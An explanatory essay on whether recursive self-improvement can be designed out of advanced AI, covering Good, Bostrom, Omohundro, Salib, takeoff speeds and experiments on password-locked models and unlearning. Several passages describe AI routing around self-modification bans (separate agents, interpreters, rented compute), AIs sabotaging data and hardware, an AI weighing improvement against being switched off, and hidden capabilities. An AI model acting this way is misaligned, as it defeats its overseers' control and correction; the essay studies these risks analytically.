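# Whether recursive self-improvement can be designed out of advanced AI, and how long a takeoff would last if it returned

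## The question and the terms it uses

One proposal for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safer is to build a very capable machine without the ability to improve itself. The machine might diagnose illnesses, draft contracts and prove theorems as well as a skilled person, but it could not make a better version of itself or design a better successor. The proposal is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does work that yields more capable AI, which then does that work better, and so on. If each round is quick and the gains are large, AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before people had worked out what to do.

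The first question is whether recursive self-improvement would stay out of advanced AI once removed, or whether someone could easily put it back. The second is how long a takeoff from human level would last if it returned. If the takeoff lasted decades, people could notice that a restriction had failed and respond, but if it lasted days, the restriction would have to hold the first time.

### The parts of an AI system

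The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. These numbers, called *weights*, hold what the network has learned. During *training*, a computer runs the network on many examples or practice tasks and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the result. *Fine-tuning* is further training, usually much shorter, that starts from weights that already work. Developers use it to add a skill or discourage unwanted behaviour. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can copy it, run it or fine-tune it.

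A *scaffold* is the ordinary software around a model (the trained network) that gives it tools, a memory and a working procedure. A simple scaffold might let a model write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. *Compute* is computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the processing power, hardware and capacity needed to develop and run AI systems. Researchers also need compute to test ideas, because often the only way to find out whether an idea works is to train a model that uses it.

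### Good's argument

The worry about a runaway loop is much older than these systems. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and contemporary of Alan Turing, set it out in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His argument takes only three sentences, which break down like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
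2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to fault, since they more or less follow from Good's definition. They also show that the proposal requires a machine that excels at every intellectual activity except one. Such a machine would not be ultraintelligent by Good's definition, which covers *all* intellectual activities.

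The argument can fail at step 4. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that requires each machine to be better than the last at designing the next one, and by enough to keep the process going. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who made the missing assumption explicit. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design future AIs. If the thesis holds, small gains in each generation add up to superintelligence after enough generations, but otherwise the loop may stop before then. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. When applied to its own code, it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more.

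The argument includes no estimate of speed either. Good guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, so he seems to have thought the gap was small. He also wrote, in a line quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, that it was more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The argument's logic may still hold, but the failed prediction is a good reason to be suspicious of dates and durations attached to it.

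### Self-modification and AI R&D automation

The loop can run through a system that changes itself, or through a system that helps to build a different one.

Self-modification means that a system changes its own code or weights. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental AI agent, rewrites its own scaffold code. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) includes this agent in a survey of systems that alter themselves at one of four layers: the instructions given to the model, its stored memories and skills, its weights, and the scaffold code. According to the paper, the Darwin Gödel Machine still depends on tests and scoring rules that people wrote.

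AI R&D automation means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, lists research tasks such as coming up with hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting odd results and deciding who gets compute, and engineering tasks such as writing code, fixing bugs, monitoring runs and assembling data. One participant from a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. The model that helped him did not need to change its own weights, because the environments were meant to improve its successor.

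So a ban on self-modification would stop the Darwin Gödel Machine but not that employee's work. A model could even design its entire successor, including the training code, and still comply. Yampolskiy had already pointed out that the word "self" is a problem here, since a system that replaces most of its own code is trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Designing out RSI therefore requires dealing with AI R&D automation as well.

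Companies disagree about how much of the loop AI must run alone before they call it RSI, as the Associated Press reports in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, defines RSI as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and the company says nobody has built one yet. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the term more loosely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI's meaning as AI helping to develop more capable systems that can contribute to further advances. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called his researchers' use of AI a "larval version" of RSI, according to Fortune (2025). Designing out RSI in the strict sense would prevent something that does not exist yet, while designing it out in the loose sense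 would take away a tool that companies use every day. The loose meaning fits the proposal better because autonomy can increase gradually, and a restriction that applied only at full autonomy would take effect very late.

By late 2026 the partial loop is well developed. AI systems write most of Anthropic's code. They run and debug experiments, grade other models' output and have begun to propose what to try next. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", which it defines, according to Fortune (2026), as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust. OpenAI also says it does not know how to reach full RSI safely.

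### Ability, inclination and permission

A designer who wants to keep AI from improving AI can try to limit its ability to do so, its inclination, or its permission and means.

In the purest form of the proposal, the model is unable to do AI research. It would fail however hard anyone pressed it, because it would lack the knowledge or skill. A developer might leave the relevant material out of the training data, or try to remove the skill from the finished weights. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the broader term "stunting" for deliberately limiting a system's faculties.) This is the only version of the proposal in which someone who stole the weights would not also get a working AI researcher.

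Removing the inclination leaves a model that could do the work but declines. Good cited a fictional machine that refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He was not reassured, because even without building a successor the machine could still "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". The modern counterpart is a model fine-tuned to refuse requests for AI research. The skill may well remain in the weights, and in casual conversation it is hard to tell a model that refuses from one that lacks the skill.

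Permission and means lie outside the model. A law can forbid the work, a company can adopt a policy against it, and an operator can withhold the compute or lock the files. Willison (2026), a post on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, quotes a proposal of this type: the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else gets access to it. The proposal changes nothing about the model and depends entirely on whether the laboratory keeps its word and whether outsiders can check.

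### How the ability could return

The developer may restore recursive self-improvement after it has been designed out. Developers hold the weights, the data and the compute, and Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push AI companies to automate their own work as rapidly as they can, even if they regard the effects as undesirable. If only a policy prevents self-improvement, the company can easily change the policy. If the model has the ability but declines to use it, a round of fine-tuning may be enough. The developer has to bring back the ability itself only when the model lacks it. The data, computation or time this takes might be called the relearning cost. The size of this cost for a system near human level is an empirical question, and probably the most important one for the proposal.

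An outsider may restore the ability. This could be a thief who copies the weights, or anyone if the developer has published them. The developer's internal policies do not bind outsiders, who can fine-tune a refusal away in private. A rival might also ignore the restricted system and build an unrestricted one. That would not technically restore the ability the first developer removed, but the world would face the same self-improvement loop. Anthropic makes a similar point about a company that pauses development alone, saying that the pause would change who the front-runner is but accomplish little else.

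Or the system may regain it. A capable general system could read textbooks and research papers in the course of other work, practise, and store what it learned in its memory. It could rewrite its scaffold, buy equipment, as Good imagined, or get help from another AI. It could do these things without plotting to improve itself. For example, a system told to make a slow piece of software run faster might improve the software that it runs on. Locking the weights would help, but it would prevent changes to only one of the four layers that Zhang and colleagues describe.

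### How long a takeoff lasts

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all such work. *Takeoff* is the transition from AGI to superintelligence, and its length is measured in calendar time. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three classes by speed and described how much opportunity each would give humans to respond.

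| Class | Length | What people could do in the time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Train new experts, try several approaches, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply systems that already exist, but not develop and deploy new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Carry out plans they had made beforehand, at most |

A takeoff of a few weeks falls between the bottom two rows. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was improbable. He used the term "crossover" for the point past which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. The proposal is to build a machine at or above human level that never reaches the crossover.

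The length of a takeoff depends on where it is defined to start and end. Bostrom's definition starts at the level of a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country and ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. The same run of progress would therefore count as a longer takeoff under his definition than under one that starts at the higher level of a skilled professional in every field and ends at the lower level of being much better than the best individual.

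Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, can be correctly cited for a takeoff of about four years, three years or less than one year, depending on which period is meant. Davidson mainly measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The median in his simulations was 2.9 years. When he counted only tasks in software and hardware research, the median rose to 4.3 years, since AI may reach the 20% mark earlier in that work. His best guess for the step from AGI to superintelligence was less than one year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold when the efficiency of that software was already doubling about once a year.

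The starting point for measuring a takeoff also varies a lot. Sarma and colleagues define AGI by performance on most economically valuable work and compare this definition with others. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, it was 2116. Framing the question differently could shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stayed the same.

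Another difficulty is that abilities arrive at different times. Anthropic reports that its model Claude is already far better than a skilled researcher at making training code run faster once somebody has set the goal, but still clearly worse at choosing which goals are worth pursuing. Someone who requires good judgement before calling a system AGI will start timing the takeoff late. By then the system may be superhuman at most other things, and the takeoff will look short partly because much of the improvement happened before the timing began.

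## Arguments about whether self-improvement can be separated from general ability

Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about whether self-improvement can be separated from general ability long before anyone could test it on a real model. They often assumed a machine that pursues a fixed goal and can read and edit its own source code. Today's leading systems are neural networks that mostly do what their users ask, so some of these arguments don't apply well to them.

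### Stunting

Bostrom's *stunting* could mean slow hardware, a small memory or a narrow supply of data, according to John Danaher, who summarised *Superintelligence* for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies). The case for stunting goes like this:

1. Redesigning an AI takes a certain amount of speed, memory and information.
2. Plenty of useful work takes less.
3. So a developer can set the limits high enough for the useful work and too low for the redesign.

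Bostrom doubted that a developer could get the amount of stunting right. Too much produces just another dumb piece of software, and too little leaves an AI that can overcome its handicaps. *Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes the target as an AI that is useful but cannot recursively improve itself out of its owner's control. Bostrom's dilemma doesn't prove that this target is impossible to reach. But too little stunting is much harder to catch than too much, because the product still works well, whereas a developer who stunts too much finds out at once that nobody wants the product.

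The second step also gets weaker as the system gets more general. A translation program needs far less speed and memory than an AI researcher does. But a machine that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work must already have enough of both to do research in biology or physics. Only a limit on information, not on hardware, could block AI research while allowing research in those fields.

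Bostrom considered this too, calling it data deprivation. His example was an AI that could process only facts about peptide chemistry. He worried that data that looked narrow might contain clues about other subjects, and that a powerful enough mind could work out a great deal by reasoning alone. This worry applies mostly to superintelligence, since a system near human level would probably not deduce how to train a neural network from facts about peptides. But a system that knows only about peptides isn't general either, so the example is little help in judging whether a developer could withhold one subject and teach all the others.

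### Artificial Stupidity

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, turned the idea into something closer to a specification. *Artificial stupidity* means limiting a machine on purpose so that it does a task no better than a human. Video-game designers do this when they make a computer-controlled enemy miss its first shot. Trazzi and Yampolskiy apply it to a whole mind:

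1. An AI could escape human control if its abilities greatly exceed ours.
2. Humans are generally intelligent in spite of tight limits on memory, speed and reasoning.
3. So a machine that had to work within similar limits could be general without becoming superintelligent.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote an upper estimate for the brain of 10^17 operations per second and put its storage at no more than about 10^15 bits. They would allow the machine far less storage, and they consider anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe because the machine could then hold roughly the whole text of the English Wikipedia. At one byte per weight, 10 gigabytes would hold a network of ten billion weights, and the largest published models are many times bigger. They concede that a cap on operations is not enough, since evolution did not optimise the brain for every task and a better-organised machine could do more with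 the same number of operations.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose separate safeguards against self-improvement, because a machine with weak hardware could buy computing power online or change its own structure. They suggest building in the rule "you shall not rewrite your own code" and encrypting the source code so that the machine has trouble altering it. They also suggest giving it human biases, such as the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long things will take), which might spoil its plans for a takeover. To the objection that the machine could talk a human into changing the code, they answer that a machine of human intelligence would lack the superhuman powers of persuasion it needed. That isn't very reassuring, since ordinary people often persuade one another to break rules, and a developer who wants a better product may change the code without being persuaded.

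In their list of limitations, they write that preventing self-improvement "might prove a very difficult problem to solve", that it might conflict with keeping the machine open to correction, and that general intelligence may be impossible under such heavy constraints.

The people who developed modern AI all worked within the limits of the human brain, so a machine capped at the same limits could in principle do what they did. It would work at human speed, which affects how long a takeoff would last, but its owner could run a great many copies. The caps would slow recursive self-improvement without removing the ability it depends on.

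### Known algorithms and no self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, suggested restricting how the machine develops instead of how much it can do. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page from a website where he set out many of his ideas, describes a powerful AI that people have built from algorithms they understand and that does not engage in extensive self-modification. His argument can be put as follows:

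1. Known algorithms may reach very high ability if they run on enough hardware.
2. People can monitor a system more easily if they understand its algorithms and those algorithms stay the same.
3. So a developer with a very large computing cluster could give up self-improvement, still get a powerful AI, and have a much simpler safety problem.

The last decade of AI development supports the first step, because developers have made a lot of progress by running variations on a known recipe at larger and larger scale. It gives less support to the second step, because developers know exactly how they train a large language model but can't simply read what it has learned from its weights.

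The page also says nobody knows whether such a machine could arrive first. That depends on how much ability self-modification adds and how early. If it adds a lot, a developer who gives it up will lose to one who doesn't, unless the two coordinate. Partly for this reason, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, did not confine itself to these designs.

Yudkowsky's definition covers what the machine does, so a system could meet it for years while remaining fully able to improve itself. According to the page, intending to build a non-self-improving AI would not be enough to get one.

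### The search for substitutes

The reason for that warning comes from "The Basic AI Drives", a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a conference talk about the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess and that nobody has told to improve itself.

1. A capable goal-directed system picks the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
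2. A better algorithm, or a faster way of learning, helps with everything the system does afterwards.
3. So for almost any goal, self-improvement is one of the most valuable actions available.
4. Blocking one way to improve doesn't make improvement any less valuable, so the system will look for another way.

Omohundro considers two ways to stop a robot from modifying itself. A designer could use the operating system to keep the robot away from its own machine code, but a sufficiently intelligent robot would treat that barrier as a problem to solve. The designer could instead give the robot "a kind of revulsion" to changing itself. The robot might then build a separate agent to do the computations that it can't do itself. It might also write an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) and make all its improvements in the code that the interpreter runs, leaving its original source code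 unchanged. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, made the general point in the title of a short post, "Self-improvement without self-modification".

Arbital's page on non-self-improving agents makes the same case with an example. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic faster, so they invented calculators. They did this because they had sums to do and disliked their way of doing them, not because they set out to defeat the limits of their brains. An AI that thinks very differently from how it would prefer to think might end up building its own equivalent of calculators. According to the page, constant supervision would catch most cases but might miss some.

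If Omohundro is right that AI systems have a strong reason to improve themselves, merely blocking self-improvement is a poor safety measure. Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* concludes that designers need a way to remove the incentive itself, because otherwise their only defence is one that the AI has every reason to defeat. The page doesn't supply such a method.

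The argument applies only to systems that weigh distant consequences. An AI that works on one task for an hour and then stops gains little from an improvement that takes a week to make and brings its benefits over years. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes the sceptical view that an AGI would have no incentive to improve itself unless somebody gave it that desire. Omohundro cites the human self-improvement industry, which he puts at $8 billion, as evidence that the urge to self-improve is a sort of force of nature. But most people spend very little of their lives on self-improvement, even though it would help with nearly all their goals, because it is slow and tiring and they have other things to do.

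An incentive to self-improve also has no effect unless the system can act on it. Omohundro assumes a system clever enough to find a way around each barrier, which is the ability that stunting would remove. His argument is therefore strong against versions of the proposal that rely on a refusal or a lock, at least for systems that pursue long-term goals, but it does not show that a developer can't remove the ability.

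### Whether self-modification differs from AI designing AI

Yudkowsky seemed to treat "self-modification" as something more than AI systems designing and building AI, and his page depends on that distinction. A commenter on the page saw "no meaningful distinction between these things".

The commenter expects AI research to be automated gradually. People already do this research with powerful computational tools, which will improve until human involvement stops being useful, and no particular moment in this process counts as self-modification. If developers can control one year's AI systems, having those systems help design the next year's doesn't make control much harder. If the systems start designing new AI against their owners' wishes, the owners have already lost control, and a ban on self-modification would come too late. The commenter thinks the distinction between self-modification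 and other AI research could matter only if takeoff were so fast that an unauthorised AI inside a careful project could grow powerful enough to threaten the project before anyone reacted.

A reply defended the distinction by arguing that AI might be good at improving AI but useless at controlling the result. Its example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that improved itself to some extent but left all the problems of control to Lenat. A neural network's developers still understand the algorithm during training, even though one could say the network is "improving itself". On this view, Yudkowsky's category matters if a rich organisation can give up the kinds of AI-made improvement that people can't understand and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

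The commenter doubted that AI would be no help at all with control. Researchers can run experiments to test whether an AI has become more capable, but they may need human judgement to tell whether it is under control. That might leave people with a comparative advantage in control work, but AI could still contribute.

The commenter has the stronger argument on whether RSI can be designed out, because the loop can run through successors as well as through self-editing. In a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, Eric Drexler similarly argues that agents which transform themselves have no natural role in recursive improvement, and that an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on them. Companies now use AI mostly as the commenter expected, as a tool that takes over more and more of the work. The defence of Yudkowsky's distinction is about whether people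 will still understand the systems that the loop produces. That matters a lot for safety, but it concerns how to run the loop, whereas the proposal is to prevent it.

### The skills that AI research shares with other work

If designing out RSI means designing out AI research, a developer has to separate AI research from everything else a general system does. The overlap argument says that this can't be done cleanly:

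1. AI research consists of programming, mathematics, designing experiments and making sense of the results.
2. A general system needs all of these for other work, such as engineering, physics and drug trials.
3. So a developer who removes them no longer has a general system, and one who leaves them in has a system with the makings of an AI researcher.

A discussion under the *Superintelligence 13* post shows how hard it is to separate self-improvement from general ability. One participant proposed a stunted AI with a list of taboo subjects, including computers, chip design and structured programming languages. A separate monitor would keep program code out of the AI's inputs. Another participant replied that understanding structure is probably an integral part of general intelligence, and that an AI with no access to its own code could still build a stronger intelligence in its memory. The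 first participant then extended the monitor to the AI's memory, where it would delete anything that looked like structured code, including code in a language the AI had invented. Such a monitor would have to recognise programming in any form, and it would delete a lot of the AI's ordinary thought as well. The first participant agreed that such an AI would be of limited use and recommended it as a service robot.

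The weak point of the overlap argument is the word "makings", because a good mathematician who can program still lacks specialised knowledge that AI research requires, such as which training methods work at large scale and why a training run has failed. A developer might remove this knowledge and leave the general skills intact. But people use general skills to acquire specialised knowledge, and mathematicians and physicists regularly move into AI research. The overlap argument therefore gives a reason to expect that relearning would take little effort. It doesn't establish how little, but researchers have measured this for several removal methods on existing models.

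Another objection is that most people are generally intelligent, yet hardly any of them could improve on the best existing AI, so a machine might also be general without being able to do so. This argument works if "general" means as able as an average person. It is much weaker for AGI, which has to match skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. A machine that could do original research in chemistry, economics and software engineering but remained hopeless at AI research would be strange, and somebody would have to keep it that way as its other abilities grew.

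It is also hard to separate AI research from other work. Suppose a hospital asks a general system to train a small neural network to spot tumours in scans. This is now ordinary medical work, but it is also small-scale AI research. If a developer removes the ability to train networks, the system can no longer do a good deal of modern science. If the ability stays, the system keeps the basic method of building AI, and the developer must hope that the step from small networks to large ones is hard.

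### The undecidability argument

A developer might try to prove that a finished system will never improve itself. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that a general test of this sort is mathematically impossible, though their proof concerns harm to humans, not self-improvement. It builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can answer that question correctly for every program and input.

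1. Suppose that some procedure could always tell whether a program will harm humans.
2. Take any program T with any input, and write a new program that runs T first and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms humans if T halts, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. So the procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No such procedure exists.

The same proof works with "builds a better AI" in place of "harms humans". A more general result, Rice's theorem, covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

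However, the proof concerns only procedures that work for *every* program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) says that Alfonseca and colleagues establish their result "only for arbitrary programs". *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes a similar point about the halting problem, which doesn't rule out an algorithm that gives correct answers for *some* inputs. For example, it is easy to tell that a program whose only instruction is "print hello" will halt.

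Alfonseca and colleagues supply a good test case themselves. A *busy beaver* is the simple program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of its size that eventually stop. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When they wrote, the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others of that size were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining five-state programs and confirmed that the best known one was the busy beaver. The general problem is still undecidable, but people solved the five-state case by proving things about particular programs.

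Alfonseca and colleagues expected this reply. They argue that restricting the class of programs can't help with superintelligence, because a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program and must take the state of the world as its input. Even for one fixed machine, then, no procedure could predict the result of every input. That is true of a machine that acts on whatever its calculations produce, but if a final stage blocks certain outputs regardless of what happened earlier, the designer can prove, without predicting anything about the calculations, that those outputs never come out.

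*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems from parts that already have proofs, since no test can work for arbitrary systems. A basic neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its input has *L* bits, a checker could in principle examine the output for all 2^*L* inputs, but an input of only 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible values, far too many to check in practice. The paper therefore suggests adding a "judge" program that examines each output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default, so the combined system is safe by construction. Putting the network in a loop, as developers do when they turn a language model into an agent, can break this guarantee, because the loop might never end. A counter that forces the system to stop after a set number of steps restores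 the guarantee.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can be no more reliable than its judge. For self-improvement, the judge would have to distinguish computer programs that advance AI from those that do something else, so the overlap problem returns. It is much harder to specify what a filter should block than to prove that it always runs.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but can take an impractical amount of computation. His example is chess, which is finite but has around 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to go through. He then considers systems that modify themselves, using a rule that turns each version of a program into the next and sometimes turns a safe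 program into an unsafe one. He proves that, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step will change that program's safety status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

The conclusion goes further than the theorem, which doesn't apply to a rule that never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. For example, a system might keep learning while every version sends its output through the same proven filter. Its behaviour would keep changing, and the guarantee would still hold. Gumbau Mezquita says that his result doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

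The result is mildly encouraging for the proposal to design out recursive self-improvement, because a machine that can't modify itself is the easiest kind to certify. But a machine with frozen code could still write a better AI as its output, so the certificate would have to rule that out as well.

### Salib's argument that an AI would hold back

Everything so far assumes that a capable AI would improve itself if it could. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses the usual argument for AI risk to challenge that assumption. He writes about what an AI would fear or want, but says readers can take these words as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

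1. Humans have reason to fear a more capable AI, because its goals may differ from theirs and nobody knows how to align them reliably.
2. An AI thinking of building a more capable successor, or turning itself into one, faces the same danger.
3. So an AI that understands the danger will not improve itself until it can align the result with its own goals.

Salib argues that an AI can't simply copy its goals to a successor, because the goal written into its training program may not be the goal it learned. He imagines an AI whose developers reward it for making paper clips, and which learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting clips in a mould is more efficient. This would be a disaster by the first AI's values, since the world's metal would now go into casting. The first AI couldn't easily pass on the goal of bending metal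 directly either, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that it can't interpret any better than people can.

Whether an AI would pause depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise the danger, to improve AI and to align a successor. There are six possible orders. In the three where it can recognise the danger before it can align a successor, it will stop and wait at some point. In the other three, it improves itself as far as it can without stopping. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three abilities and alignment the hardest, since most people can follow the plot of a film about killer robots, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts a plateau at around human level, "at least if the AIs have their way".

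Omohundro also says that an accidental change of goals would be terrible by the system's own standards, and that the system would want to study itself carefully before modifying itself. He expects improvement to follow that study, whereas Salib expects a long delay because he thinks the alignment problem is very hard.

But some improvements don't put the system's goals at risk. An AI could run on faster hardware or make copies of itself. Salib answers that copies might compete, since a copy of an AI that wants to maximise the metal *it* bends would be a rival. He also says that better hardware might require building a semiconductor factory, which people would notice. This overlooks cheaper options. An AI could rent computing power, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy feared, or make its existing software more efficient. It could also write itself better tools, and researchers have built systems that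 improve this way while their weights stay fixed. None of these changes requires training a new mind with unknown goals. Salib suggests that even a large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities. That is possible, but the risk is a much weaker deterrent than the prospect of a successor with different goals.

An AI that can align its successors has no reason to delay improving itself. Salib replies that if alignment turned out to be easy, humans would probably have solved it too, which would make the world safer. This is sensible but incomplete, because he also expects that if humans themselves push AI beyond human level, the resulting systems will solve alignment before we do and then produce successors that serve their goals and not ours. An AI might also accept a risky improvement if the alternative were worse. For example, it would have less to lose if it expected to be switched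 off soon, and Salib himself notes that people stop running old models when better ones arrive.

The biggest gap in Salib's argument is that it applies only to an AI that is free to decide whether to improve itself. In the research now under way at AI companies, an employee asks for code or an experiment, and the model supplies it. Salib accepts that humans could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, possibly using narrow AI tools with no awareness of their own goals, which he calls "a serious danger". He speculates that a few AIs might band together to stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs and damaging hardware. Even if that worked, a developer could hardly rely on it, because those AIs would already have escaped human control.

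## Experiments that remove abilities from models and try to restore them

Researchers have removed abilities from real language models and then measured how much training it takes to restore them. Most of them wanted to prevent the misuse of AI for biological or cyber attacks, and they rarely discuss recursive self-improvement. But their measurements are the best available evidence on relearning, and the results differ enormously between methods. The training needed ranges from a few steps to a large share of the text the model would have needed to learn the subject originally.

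Language models process text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). They gain most of their knowledge during *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, by learning to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. Researchers usually measure how much fine-tuning a model needs to relearn an ability in tokens or steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights.

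### Hidden and absent abilities

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not show it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that have an ability but don't show it. They say a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. The prompt must not supply the capability. For example, someone testing for French may ask the model to act as a professional translator, but may not paste in a French dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from a developer if the model possesses it and the developer doesn't know which prompt brings it out.

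Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the programming test, a model with 7 billion weights imitated the poor code of a model with 1 billion, so without the password it seemed barely able to program. They then tried to recover the skill by fine-tuning, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Fine-tuning on one group of problems also restored performance on others, including some that had a different password.

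So someone who can fine-tune the model can restore a hidden ability with almost no effort. Much the same is probably true of the ability to do AI research in a model that has only learned to refuse it.

Fine-tuning was less reliable when the demonstrations were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them well. In those cases, performance stayed below its ceiling no matter how many demonstrations Greenblatt and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, often closed much of the gap as long as somebody could recognise a good answer. The reliance on good demonstrations is a problem for a developer who wants to confirm that a system near or above human level can't do AI research. If no human can write good demonstrations, a failed attempt to bring out the ability is only weak evidence that the system lacks it.

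### Unlearning after training

The cheapest way to remove an ability starts from a finished model. The developer collects a *forget set* of text on the unwanted subject and a *retain set* of other text, then fine-tunes the model to do badly on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set. One common version, Gradient Difference, minimises this quantity:

Loss = −Loss(forget) + α × Loss(retain)

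The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly, and α controls how strongly the training protects everything else. Another version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), scrambles the network's internal activity on text from the forget set and is meant to preserve its activity on other text. Researchers often use RMU as the baseline that new methods have to beat.

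Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether unlearning methods delete information or hide it. They count information as deleted only if nothing about it can be inferred from the model's weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has lost that date, its weights should look the same as they would if the organization had been founded in 1949, apart from the random variation in any training run. Formally, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

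They couldn't measure this directly, so they used an indirect test:

1. Choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them into five groups of 157.
2. Make the model unlearn all five groups.
3. Fine-tune it on four of them.
4. Test it on the fifth.

The four groups don't contain the answers to the fifth, so if the model improves on the fifth, those answers must still have been in its weights.

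Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and set the strength of the unlearning so that accuracy on other questions fell by no more than 5%. When the model had learned the facts in pretraining, fine-tuning on 628 of them brought accuracy on the held-back facts to at least 88% of the original model's, with every unlearning method they tried. In one set of runs, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, and fine-tuning still recovered most of the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove.

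The unlearning methods did better on invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had just taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery stayed below 35% for two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make its effects easier to reverse. Experiments that teach a model made-up facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

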